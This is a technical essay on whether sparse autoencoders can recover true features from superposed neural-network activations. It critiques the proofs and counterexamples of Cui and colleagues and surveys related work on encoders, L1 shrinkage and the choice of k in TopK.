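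The limit comes from the bare ReLU and doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders in general. JumpReLU, for example, sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and every interference is below 0.1. A lone feature with a value between 0.1 and 1 then passes through exactly, while all the other latents stay at zero. Far more than 2n_p directions can have interferences this small, provided there are enough dimensions.

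TopK also avoids the sign condition, but only with k = 1. A unit vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other unit vector, so the largest latent always belongs to the active feature. If latents cannot be negative, zero error on single-feature inputs also forces each of the n latents to match a different feature. This is the k = 1 case of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, with an encoder that an autoencoder can compute.

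The appendices of both versions instead give a range of k that starts at 2. The upper end is n_m minus the largest number of negative interferences that any feature has. This limit prevents TopK from keeping negative values, but TopK can still keep positive interference. With the directions e1, e2 and (0.6, 0.8), no interference is negative, so the range allows k = 2. The activation e1 has inner products (1, 0, 0.6) with these directions, and TopK keeps both the 1 and the 0.6.

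### Four examples offered as proof of necessity

A condition is necessary if recovery fails in every case that violates it. A single example of failure shows only that the remaining conditions are not sufficient on their own. The June version supports its claim of necessity with four such examples, three of which use the directions e1, e2 and −e2.

The paper's example against dense features uses x = (1, 1, 0) and gives the resulting code as (1, 0, 0), but the printed matrices produce (1, 1, 0). The activation is (1, 1), its inner products with the three directions are (1, 1, −1), and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. The code equals x, so recovery succeeds with two of the three features active, although the example is meant to show failure. The input (1, 1, 1) does fail as intended, because its activation is (1, 0) and its code is (1, 0, 0).

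There is a general argument for this condition. With more features than dimensions, there is a non-zero vector v with W_p v = 0. For e1, e2 and −e2, one such vector is (0, 1, 1). If all features are active in an input x and their values can vary continuously, then x + tv is also a possible input for small enough non-zero t. Both inputs have the same activation, so no encoder of any kind can return the right code for both. If features are active independently, all of them are active with probability (1 − S)^n, which is above zero for every S below 1. Exact recovery of every input is therefore impossible unless S equals 1, in which case no feature is ever active.

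This makes extreme sparsity necessary in a literal but weak sense. For n = 200 and S = 0.9, the probability that all features are active is 10^−200, so an autoencoder that failed only then would be perfect in practice. Smaller groups of features, such as the pair e2 and −e2, can also be ambiguous. Their practical importance depends on how often they are active and how large the resulting errors are.

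To show that the activation function is necessary, Cui and colleagues remove it. In their example, the input x = (0, 0, 1) has the activation (0, −1), and the encoder has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Decoding with the encoder's transpose recovers every activation exactly, so the loss is zero, but the code is (0, −1, 0) instead of x. The arithmetic is right, but the example covers only one of many linear encoders with zero loss. The dimension count used to prove O'Neill and colleagues' theorem covers all of them, so some non-linearity is necessary whenever there are more features than dimensions.

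A related example adds an L1 penalty to the linear autoencoder. It has a single dimension in which two features point in the directions 1 and −1, and the input is x = (1, 0). With encoder weights a and b, the loss is

(1 − a² − b²)² + λ(|a| + |b|).

The paper wrongly states that both weights have size λ/2 at the minimum, or √2/2 if that is smaller. For λ = 1/2, the weights (1/4, 1/4) give a loss of 0.766 + 0.25 = 1.016, while the weights (1, 0) give a loss of 0.5. The weights (1, 0) also return the correct code for this input, but they fail on the other feature, since x = (0, 1) has the activation −1 and receives the code (−1, 0). The conclusion that an L1 penalty can't replace the activation function is still correct, because the dimension count applies to any linear encoder, whatever the penalty.

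The remaining example, on width, gives the autoencoder two latents for the three features e1, e2 and −e2 and again uses x = (0, 0, 1). If the two latents are to match features one and two, both must be zero, so the decoder returns (0, 0) instead of the activation (0, −1). Identity weights produce these correct latent values, since ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0), although the paper concludes that no weights can. Only the reconstruction fails. Two latents cannot represent three features separately, but the example doesn't show whether a narrow autoencoder can recover some of them.

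### The synthetic test

The June version also tests the conditions on artificial data with n = 200 and n_p = 20. Cui and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations, varying one condition at a time and keeping the others at their best setting. They varied the width (from 20 to 200 latents), S and the activation function (none, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.1, or TopK with k = 2).

Their score was the average number of true features that a latent responds to. For each feature in each sample, they set all the other features to zero and encoded the result. They then summed each latent's values for that feature over the samples, and counted the latent as responding to the feature if the sum exceeded a threshold. With 200 latents and full recovery, each latent should respond to one feature.

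Lower scores are better, and the score fell in all three comparisons. It decreased as S rose from 0.2 to 0.8, with values between roughly 2 and 4 features per latent. It was also lower for wider autoencoders, with values between roughly 1.5 and 4, and for autoencoders with an activation function. Cui and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient.

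The test doesn't come close to the situation in the theorems. Even at S = 0.8, inputs have 40 active features on average, twice the number of dimensions. Fewer than one non-zero input in 10^17 has only one active feature. The scores also stayed above 1, so the test shows a trend towards more specific latents but no full recovery.

The scoring method encodes features only in isolation, so it can't detect errors that arise when features occur together. Its sums also depend directly on S. A feature is active in 80% of samples at S = 0.2 but in only 20% at S = 0.8, so the same latent would accumulate a sum a quarter as large. With a fixed threshold, fewer features would count at higher S even if the autoencoder had not changed.

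Width affects the score in a similar way. With 20 latents, a score of 4 would mean only 80 pairs of a latent and a feature that activates it, so at least 120 of the 200 features would activate no latent strongly enough to count. A low score can therefore mean either that the latents are specific or that the autoencoder misses most of the features.

The 2026 version keeps only the comparison across levels of sparsity. It uses a ReLU autoencoder with 200 latents and draws the values of active features evenly between 0 and 1. The score again falls as S rises.

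### A closed form for every level of sparsity

Cui and colleagues retitled the revised paper *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* and now conclude, more pessimistically, that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. They removed the four counterexamples and added a theorem that gives the best weights at every S. If n_m ≥ n and the superposed directions form digons (pairs of opposite directions) or polygons, W_pᵀ minimises the loss, up to reordering and spare latents. They derive from this formula that co-occurring features shrink or vanish in the code, and propose a reweighted loss as a partial remedy.

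For digons, the theorem is correct. With e1, e2 and −e2, W_pᵀ reconstructs every input exactly, so no other weights can do better. A triangle gives a different result. One of the examples in Cui and colleagues has three directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (0, 1), w2 = (√3/2, −1/2), w3 = (−√3/2, −1/2).

For x = (1, 1, 0), the activation is w1 + w2 = (√3/2, 1/2), and its inner products with the three directions are (1/2, 1/2, −1). ReLU returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the decoder produces half of the activation, with a squared error of 0.25.

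The theorem allows four latents, because four is more than three. They can point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For any activation (a, b), one latent in each opposite pair then equals |a| or |b|, and the other is zero. The decoder therefore reconstructs every input exactly, including (√3/2, 1/2). W_pᵀ with a spare latent makes an error whenever exactly two features are active, so it is not a minimiser for any S strictly between 0 and 1.

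The theorem also fails with exactly three latents. Suppose every active feature has the value 1, and lengthen all three rows of W_pᵀ so that each reconstruction grows by a factor of 1 + ε. An input with one active feature now has a squared error of ε² instead of zero. An input with two active features has an error of (1 − ε)²/4 instead of 1/4. With no features or all three, the activation is zero and there is no error. Weighting these errors by their probabilities gives an expected loss of

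3S²(1 − S)ε² + 3S(1 − S)²(1 − ε)²/4.

The loss is lowest at ε = (1 − S)/(1 + 3S), which is positive for every S below 1. At S = 0.5, the best ε is 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.094 to 0.075. The best ε approaches zero only as S approaches 1, which agrees with the theorem for extreme sparsity.

The proof wrongly replaces the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero with the requirement that the average reconstruction error is the zero vector. The triangle meets this requirement because the errors for the three possible pairs of active features are −w1/2, −w2/2 and −w3/2, which add up to zero by symmetry. But the gradient contains products of the errors with the latents and the activations, and these products don't cancel. Even a zero gradient would not prove that the loss is at its minimum.

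The proof also assigns every pair of directions in a group of p features the interference −1/(p − 1), which is correct for digons and triangles but not for polygons with more sides. In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions have a positive interference of about 0.31. Any five directions in a plane must have some positive interference, because at most 2d = 4 directions can avoid it.

The pessimistic conclusion does not depend on this theorem. If there are more features than dimensions and all combinations can occur, the argument from W_p v = 0 shows that no encoder can recover every input exactly. But a trained autoencoder need not have the amount of shrinkage that Cui and colleagues calculate for W_pᵀ, because other weights can have a lower loss.

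The four latents along the axes are also a problem for the claim that the three conditions are sufficient. When only feature two is active, with value 1, its activation (√3/2, −1/2) produces 0.87 on the latent along (1, 0) and 0.5 on the latent along (0, −1). The autoencoder splits one feature across two latents, yet its error is zero, however close S is to 1. No interference in the triangle is positive, and there are more latents than features, but the loss is no lower for the true dictionary than for this false one. In n_p dimensions, the same construction needs 2n_p latents. The autoencoder in the 2026 version's synthetic test had 200 latents for 20 dimensions, where 40 would be enough for perfect reconstruction whatever the true features are.

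## How sparse the true features must be

The recovery theorems of Cui and colleagues hold in the limit where S approaches 1 and almost every non-zero input has exactly one active feature. With many features, the share of non-zero inputs that have only one depends almost entirely on a = n(1 − S), the average number of active features per input, and is close to

a / (e^a − 1).

To reach 90%, a must be about 0.2, which leaves about 82% of all inputs without any active feature.

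Language models probably operate far from this limit. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. Even though S is then 0.9995, only about one non-zero input in 10^20 has a single active feature. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder on a layer of GPT-2 small, it used about 36 latents per input. The number of active features may differ from the number of active latents, but the one-feature limit would be a fair description only if the latent count were more than a hundred times too high.

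The usual assumption about language models is much weaker. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) states it as the hypothesis that a typical activation can be represented with far fewer features than it has dimensions, which fifty active features in 4,096 dimensions would easily satisfy.

### Shrinking and vanishing

If the encoder is W_pᵀ and all feature directions have length one, latent i receives

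x_i + Σ x_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩,

where the sum runs over the other active features. When no interference is positive, other features can only lower this value. Cui and colleagues call the result feature shrinking, or feature vanishing if nothing is left.

Their example of shrinking is the earlier one with the directions e1, e2 and −e2, where an input with feature values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) gets the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature two is the strongest in the input, but latent one has the highest value in the code, so a researcher who describes the input by its strongest latent would name the wrong feature.

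An example of vanishing uses three directions 120 degrees apart and the input (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Each pair of directions has an interference of −1/2, so each latent loses half the sum of the other two features. The latents receive 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The code is therefore (0.3, 0, 0), with two of the three features missing.

These errors have different causes. In the shrinking example, the true features and the code produce the same activation. The autoencoder returned the sparser of the two, which is the best a search for sparse codes could have done, because superposition had already destroyed the information needed to tell them apart.

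In the vanishing example, the three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every feature leaves the activation unchanged. Because of this superposition, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation. But (0.4, 0.2, 0) is the only nonnegative code that does so with at most two non-zero entries, so a search for the sparsest nonnegative code would find it. The one-step encoder returned (0.3, 0, 0) and missed feature two, although the activation contained evidence of it.

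Now suppose the true input had been (0.4, 0.2, 0). Superposition would have lost no information, because sparsity singles out the correct code, but the encoder would still have returned (0.3, 0, 0). This encoder can therefore fail with only two active features, even where the theory of sparse codes guarantees a unique answer.

### How much is lost before encoding

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a limit on how well any method can recover the true features from a compressed activation. The limit is on how much a decoder can reduce the squared error in those features compared with always guessing zero. For a class of symmetric, bell-shaped distributions of feature values, this reduction is at most a constant times the number of dimensions in the activation, however many features there are.

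For example, if 40 features are active in 20 dimensions and their values are independent, normally distributed and average zero, even a decoder that knows which features are active can recover at most half of their total squared size. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test had this ratio of active features to dimensions on average at S = 0.8. Its values were never negative, so one half is only a guide, but much of the failure in that test would probably have remained even with a perfect encoder.

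With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound doesn't rule anything out. The classical theorems are even less restrictive, since a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has unique codes for up to 384 active features. Uniqueness therefore doesn't require limiting the code to one active feature, and that restriction comes from the simple encoder and from a proof that takes S to 1.

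### Why one step falls short

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem on the amortisation gap, introduced earlier, has a short proof. Let G = W_m W_p be the matrix that maps the true features to the latents' inputs. Suppose that ReLU(Gx) = x for every nonnegative x with at most two active features.

If only feature i is active, with value 1, latent i must equal 1, so G_ii = 1. If feature j is also active with value 1, latent i receives G_ii + G_ij and must still equal 1, so G_ij = 0. This holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But G passes through a space of only n_p dimensions, so its rank is at most n_p, which is smaller than n.

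Adding an offset doesn't help if the active features can take a range of values. JumpReLU and TopK don't help either, because they also pass on the value of an active latent unchanged.

As O'Neill and colleagues point out, earlier theorems that seem to contradict this result assume that the codes are random and that the encoder weights start near the true dictionary, and they guarantee success only with high probability.

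Finding the right support is also easier than finding the right values. Suppose k features are active, with values between x_min and x_max, and no interference exceeds μ in absolute value. With W_pᵀ as the encoder, every active latent receives at least x_min − (k − 1)μ x_max, and every inactive latent receives at most kμ x_max. TopK therefore selects exactly the right features if

x_min > (2k − 1)μ x_max.

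For an ideally spread dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.0325. TopK then finds the correct support for up to 15 features of equal strength, or up to 8 if the strongest is twice as strong as the weakest. A least-squares fit of the selected atoms would give the features' exact values. So even a one-step encoder can often identify several active features if interference is low and k is right.

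A ReLU encoder with a suitable offset can also come close to recovering the feature values. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) uses the offset to cancel the average interference, leaving only the variation around the average. It proves approximate recovery with high probability when the directions interfere little, and its bound improves as the features become sparser. Part of that improvement comes from averaging the error over all features. If 10 of 1,000 features have the value 1 and the rest are 0, a code of all zeros has an average error of only 0.01.

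The cost of a simple encoder appears when many features are active. To keep the total error below ε on every k-sparse input, it is enough to keep each interference below ε/k. Fitting n directions with interference at most μ takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n / μ², so the requirement becomes

k² log n / ε².

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a linear read-out cannot do much better, even if it reads each feature along a different direction from the one used to store it. Adding an offset and an activation function makes little difference. A search for sparse codes needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a search needs, but quadruples the dimensions a simple encoder needs.

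### What further steps recover

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered feature values. When every method had the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and an iterative search that started from the standard encoder's code scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%. Its lead over the standard autoencoder was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible, as one would expect if the encoder limits recovery.

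Nelson and colleagues ran a larger test, with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active features per input. Two random directions in this space typically have an interference of about 0.036. The contributions of the 40 active features to an inactive latent partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.23 times the size of an active feature. But the largest sum among the 4,056 inactive latents is more than 0.8 times the size of an active feature, which is enough to displace a weak one.

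Their improved encoder corrects such errors by repeating the calculation. Leaving out offsets, each step computes

z_new = σ(A z_old + W x_p),

starting from z = 0, where σ keeps the 40 entries with the largest absolute values and A is another learned matrix. If W is the transpose of the dictionary and A is the identity minus WD, each step adds back what interference from the active latents took away.

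The three directions 120 degrees apart illustrate this. The input is (0.4, 0.2, 0) and σ is ReLU. W is W_pᵀ, so the matrix A has zeros on its diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else. The first step gives the same wrong code as before, (0.3, 0, 0). The second adds half of 0.3 to latent two, which gives (0.3, 0.15, 0). The third gives (0.375, 0.15, 0), and after five steps the code is (0.394, 0.188, 0), close to the correct (0.4, 0.2, 0).

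Nelson and colleagues trained several autoencoders with each encoder and compared the runs in pairs. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. They also kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, the step-by-step search described earlier, to see how consistent the codes could be. In a harder version of the test, the true atoms formed clusters of similar directions.

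| True atoms | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Support overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One step | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | One step | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | Five steps | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

With random atoms, two runs shared about 26 of their 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.487. Matching pursuit raised the overlap to 0.913 without changing the dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. Training with five steps also improved the dictionaries. Clustered atoms interfere more strongly, and they left some disagreement even with the better encoder.

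These overlaps measure how well the runs agree with each other, so they do not prove that the runs found the true dictionary. But an error of 0.001 on noiseless data, with only 40 of 4,096 latents active, would be hard to reach with a very different dictionary. The test shows that a fast encoder can handle 40 active features at once when the data fit the model exactly. Real activations may not fit it. On the language model Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder lowered the error but made the runs agree less.

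### What a single latent can detect

An encoder's activation function also limits the shape of the region in which a latent is active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that for ReLU and JumpReLU this region is always a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can match a feature only if a flat boundary separates the activations with the feature from those without it.

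Superposition can violate this condition even when only two features are active at once. For the directions 120 degrees apart, the activations that contain feature two, alone or with one other feature, fill a 240-degree sector. A ReLU latent is active on a half-plane, which covers only 180 degrees, so no latent can be active on exactly the inputs that contain feature two.

Under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, which allows other shapes. When two features are active in this example, their latents always have the two largest values, so TopK with k = 2 selects the right pair if negative values are allowed. The values are still wrong, and the usual requirement that latents be nonnegative removes a latent from the pair whenever its value is negative.

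Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for one concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the best latents matched each concept. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one.

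TopK had a different weakness in a second test, where five clusters occupied subspaces of 6 to 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, because it uses the same number of latents for every input. ReLU and JumpReLU could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder that activates latents according to their distance from the input. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster, but it assumes that distance separates concepts. All these clusters were mutually exclusive, whereas superposed features add up within one activation. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the encoders' built-in assumptions but don't measure how many superposed features an autoencoder can recover.

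### Correct dictionary, wrong code

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* gives an upper bound on the error that can remain in the code even if the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and on how sparse the features are. For the one-step encoder W_pᵀ, the interference sum gives a simple version of the bound, in which each latent is wrong by at most kμ x_max. With μ = 0.0325 and k = 15, this is 0.49 times the largest feature. At k = 40 it exceeds the largest feature and is too loose to be useful, although typical errors would be much smaller.

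The paper's lower bound comes from instability between encoder and decoder. An encoder that recovers every valid code must return the same code when given that code's reconstruction, so if the code changes, the encoder has made an error somewhere. The paper proposes a training penalty that encourages consistency among the latents, which improved recovery on synthetic data.

However, a consistent code can still be wrong. The wrong code (0.5, 0.2, 0) from the shrinking example decodes to (0.5, 0.2), and encoding that activation gives (0.5, 0.2, 0) again. The code (0.3, 0, 0) from the vanishing example also returns to itself, so a consistency check would miss both errors.

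### Reweighting the loss

Cui and colleagues propose changing the reconstruction loss instead. Let e be the difference between the true features and the code. With W_m = W_pᵀ, the autoencoder minimises the average of ‖W_p e‖², but recovering the features requires the average of ‖e‖² to be small. Their reweighted loss multiplies each dimension of the reconstruction error by its own weight before squaring. They recommend weights near 1 for dimensions that represent a single feature and smaller weights for dimensions shared by several features, so that the loss is closer to ‖e‖².

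The directions e1, e2 and −e2 show when weighting the loss can work. Features two and three share the vertical axis. If their errors are δ₂ and δ₃ and that axis has weight γ, they contribute γ²(δ₂ − δ₃)² to the loss, while the true error is δ₂² + δ₃². If the errors are equal and opposite, the unweighted loss is twice the true error, and setting γ² = 1/2 corrects it. If the errors are equal, the loss is zero whatever the weight. This happens in the shrinking example, where both errors are 0.8.

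In practice W_p is unknown, so Cui and colleagues used each dimension's variance as a rough sign of how few features share it. They raised the variance to a power α to set the weights. On synthetic data with dense features, the reweighted autoencoder came closer to the true features than the standard one, with similar reconstruction error. Both autoencoders received the same activations, so the improvement must come from better use of the information left after superposition.

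In TopK autoencoders with k = 32, trained on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, reweighting with α = 1 raised the auto-interpretability score in every layer, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average). With α = 0.5, the average gain was 1.4 points, and the score fell slightly in two layers.

To compute this score, one language model reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict which other inputs activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high score means that the latent activates in a pattern that a short description can capture.

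The score is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the latents recover the true features. Each latent is scored separately, so a true feature that no latent represents doesn't lower the score. The score also doesn't measure whether a latent responds as strongly as it should. A latent whose activation drops from 1.0 to 0.2 whenever a second feature appears can still score well, because the description comes from inputs where the latent was strongly active.

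O'Neill and colleagues' results also suggest that the methods that best recover true features do not always learn the most interpretable latents. Sparse coding recovered the synthetic features best, but on GPT-2 its latents scored about the same as the standard autoencoder's, with a median F1 of around 0.6. The encoder with a hidden layer scored 0.83, although it had recovered the synthetic codes only slightly better than the standard encoder when the dictionary was unknown. They suspect that they did not train sparse coding well enough on GPT-2, which could explain its low score.

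## Why the codes must be sparse too

Even when the true features are very sparse, an autoencoder may fail to recover them if it can use more latents than there are active features. ReLU sets negative values to zero but does not limit how many latents stay active. In the simplified autoencoder of Cui and colleagues, which has tied weights and no penalty, a wrong dictionary can therefore reach zero loss even when every input contains a single feature.

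### Two false solutions with zero loss

Suppose three features have directions w1, w2 and w3 of length one that lie 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero. The autoencoder has three latents, and row i of its encoder is −√2 w_i, so latent i points directly away from feature i.

Suppose only feature one is active, with value 1, so the activation is w1. Latent one receives −√2, which ReLU sets to zero. Both w2 and w3 have an inner product of −1/2 with w1, so latents two and three each receive −√2 × (−1/2) = 0.707. The code is (0, 0.707, 0.707), and the decoder, which uses the same weights, returns

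0.707 × (−√2 w2) + 0.707 × (−√2 w3) = −(w2 + w3) = w1.

The reconstruction is exact, and by symmetry the same is true for the other two features. But each latent responds to two features rather than one.

The second example has four features, along e1, −e1, e2 and −e2, and four latents. Turning the true dictionary by 45 degrees gives the atoms

(1, 1)/√2, (−1, 1)/√2, (−1, −1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

For the activation e1 = (1, 0), the latents receive (0.707, −0.707, −0.707, 0.707), and ReLU keeps the first and the fourth. The decoder adds 0.707 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5) and 0.707 × (1, −1)/√2 = (0.5, −0.5), which gives (1, 0). The other three features work the same way. Any other angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees also gives zero loss, with the two active latents at cos θ and sin θ, so a continuum of wrong dictionaries fits as well as the true one.

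Both examples meet the stated hypotheses of the 2025 uniqueness theorem: ReLU, exactly as many latents as features, and S as close to 1 as we like. They also meet the non-positive interference requirement that Cui and colleagues added in 2026, since the interferences are −1/2 in the triangle and 0 or −1 in the square. The theorem is therefore false for ReLU, even if uniqueness is only required up to reordering.

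The June proof has a gap. Cui and colleagues derive the condition W_p = W_mᵀ ReLU(W_m W_p), which any solution with zero error on single-feature inputs must satisfy, and then assert that W_pᵀ is its only solution. In the revised version, they argue this for two features in two dimensions, with W_p equal to the identity matrix, and extend the result to every W_p without further steps. But those two features are perpendicular, so the case involves no superposition, which the false solutions above depend on.

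Inputs with several active features can break the tie in the triangle. If every active feature has the value 1, features one and two together produce w1 + w2 = −w3, which lies along an atom of the false dictionary. The false dictionary thus needs one latent for a pair of features and two for a single feature, while the true dictionary needs the reverse. With both dictionaries rescaled to their best lengths, the true one has an expected loss of 0.0066 at S = 0.9, against 0.0187 for the false one. At S = 0.4, where pairs are more common than single features, the false one has the lower loss, 0.062 against 0.079. The true dictionary wins for every S above 1/2, but its advantage shrinks to zero as S approaches 1.

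In the square, two perpendicular pairs of opposite atoms reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, whichever way we turn them. The loss is therefore zero at every level of sparsity, and minimizing it doesn't determine the rotation.

### Restoring uniqueness

Allowing only one active latent rules out both false solutions, because neither can then reconstruct every input. In the triangle, TopK with k = 1 has to drop one of two equal latents, so it returns −w2 or −w3 instead of w1. In the square, it returns (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0).

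| Features | Dictionary | Active latents | Total activation | Squared error with ReLU | Squared error with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | True | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | Reversed, length √2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Square | True | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | Turned by 45° | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 |

A limit of two active latents is not enough, because the false codes have exactly two and pass through TopK unchanged. For the square, k = 2 is within the range that Cui and colleagues recommend for TopK, which is 2 to 3 in this case. For the triangle, no value of k falls within their range.

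An L1 penalty also works, since the false codes have a total activation of 1.41 and the true ones a total of 1. This is not a coincidence of the two examples. Suppose an autoencoder with tied weights reconstructs an activation of length one exactly, so that the activation equals the sum of z_j v_j, where v_j is the atom of latent j. Taking the inner product of both sides with the activation gives

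1 = Σ z_j (v_j · x_p) = Σ z_j²,

because an active latent's value is the inner product of its atom with the activation. Nonnegative numbers whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1, and the sum equals 1 only if a single one of them is non-zero. Among all solutions with zero error on single-feature inputs, the total activation is therefore lowest when each feature has one latent that points exactly along it. A small L1 penalty also rules out the four latents along the axes from the earlier triangle example, which split one feature into 0.87 and 0.5, a total of 1.37.

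Cui and colleagues' remark that a sparsity penalty such as L1 is unnecessary holds for TopK with k = 1, where the activation function itself imposes the limit, but not for ReLU. The second of their three conditions should therefore require codes as sparse as the true features, which a "sparse activation function" doesn't guarantee. The classical theorems include this requirement, since they compare the true solution only with alternatives that have the same sparsity limit k.

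### What an L1 penalty costs

The penalty that removes the false solutions also causes the shrinkage described earlier. For a single atom of length one whose inner product with the activation is x, the loss for a code z is (x − z)² + λz. This loss is lowest at z = x − λ/2, or at z = 0 if x is below λ/2, so weak features get a code of zero.

This rule, called soft thresholding, shrinks signals most when they consist of many weak features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) derives a formula for how much of such a signal remains. With λ = 0.4, a single feature of size 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. If a signal of the same total size is instead spread over 100 perpendicular features, with normally distributed values and a standard deviation of 0.1, only values beyond ±0.2 remain, each reduced in magnitude by 0.2. By the formula,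 the signal then keeps about 1% of its squared size.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that active latents in trained autoencoders lost up to about 25% of their magnitude when about 22 were active per input. This happened partly because suppressing correlated features required a large penalty. Refitting the active latents' magnitudes afterwards can undo the shrinkage but can't recover features that fell below the threshold.

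The penalty depends on total activation, not on the number of active latents, so it can also favor a wrong atom. If two perpendicular features often occur together, each with value 1, the penalty when they do is 2λ with a separate latent for each feature and 1.41λ with a single latent along their sum.

### When k is too small

TopK avoids shrinkage but requires choosing k, and nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. Researchers have usually treated the choice as a trade-off between better reconstruction with a larger k and simpler codes with a smaller one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a wrong k makes the dictionary itself wrong.

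In their smallest example, an autoencoder with k = 1 represents two perpendicular features, f1 and f2. f1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur together in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. Active features always have the value 1. The true dictionary reconstructs f1 perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both features occur it can reconstruct only one, which leaves a squared error of 1 and an expected loss of 0.4. If the first atom points along 0.6 f1 + 0.4 f2 instead, the error is 0.308 when f1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, so the expected loss falls to 0.154.

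An even worse dictionary, with one atom along f1 and the other along f1 + f2, lowers the loss further, to zero, because every input matches an atom exactly. The autoencoder then has one latent for "feature one alone", another for "both", and none for feature two.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for perpendicular features, tied weights and no offsets. Suppose that on some inputs TopK keeps feature i but drops feature j, although both are active. Tilt atom i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. On those inputs, the error in the plane of the two features changes from x_j² to

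(x_j − εx_i)² / (1 + ε²),

which at first falls at the rate 2x_i x_j. On all other inputs, the error grows only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the expected loss, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will leave it.

They observed this in a toy model with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and feature zero was positively correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so k is an average and can be a fraction. With k = 2, the autoencoder learned the features perfectly. With k = 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of feature zero, even though training started at the true dictionary. This component was negative when they made the correlations negative, and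 there was no mixing without correlation.

The proof doesn't explain these signs. Feature values are positive, so x_i x_j is positive, and the first-order argument predicts positive mixing even for independent or negatively correlated features. The results probably differ because the trained autoencoders had offsets. An offset can add the average amount of a dropped feature to every reconstruction, so the latents supply only the departures from that average. These departures are positive for features that tend to occur together and negative for features that tend to exclude each other.

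Negative components are a particular problem for interpretation because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative Harry Potter component. Steering a model with this latent also pushes it away from Harry Potter, and the direction away from Harry Potter may not correspond to any concept.

The proof applies whenever any input has more than k active features, so setting k to the average number of active features is not enough for ordinary TopK. If the five toy features were independent, about 32% of inputs would contain more than two of them. BatchTopK helps by giving some inputs more latents than others. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns to choose k for each input, on the grounds that a constant k adds noise to simple inputs and misses structure in complex ones. A fixed cutoff also makes latents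 compete. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines latents that drop out when a text is rephrased because latents that had ranked just below the cutoff overtake them.

### Why better reconstruction can mean a worse dictionary

A larger toy model had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At k = 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder also had lower error at the other values of k below 11, including k = 1, where its latents barely resembled the true features.

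Researchers commonly compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents and preferring the lower curve. In this toy model, this method would rule out the true dictionary for every k below 11. The comparison is misleading because the true dictionary must omit the features that exceed the limit, while a mixed dictionary can partly represent them with its allowed latents.

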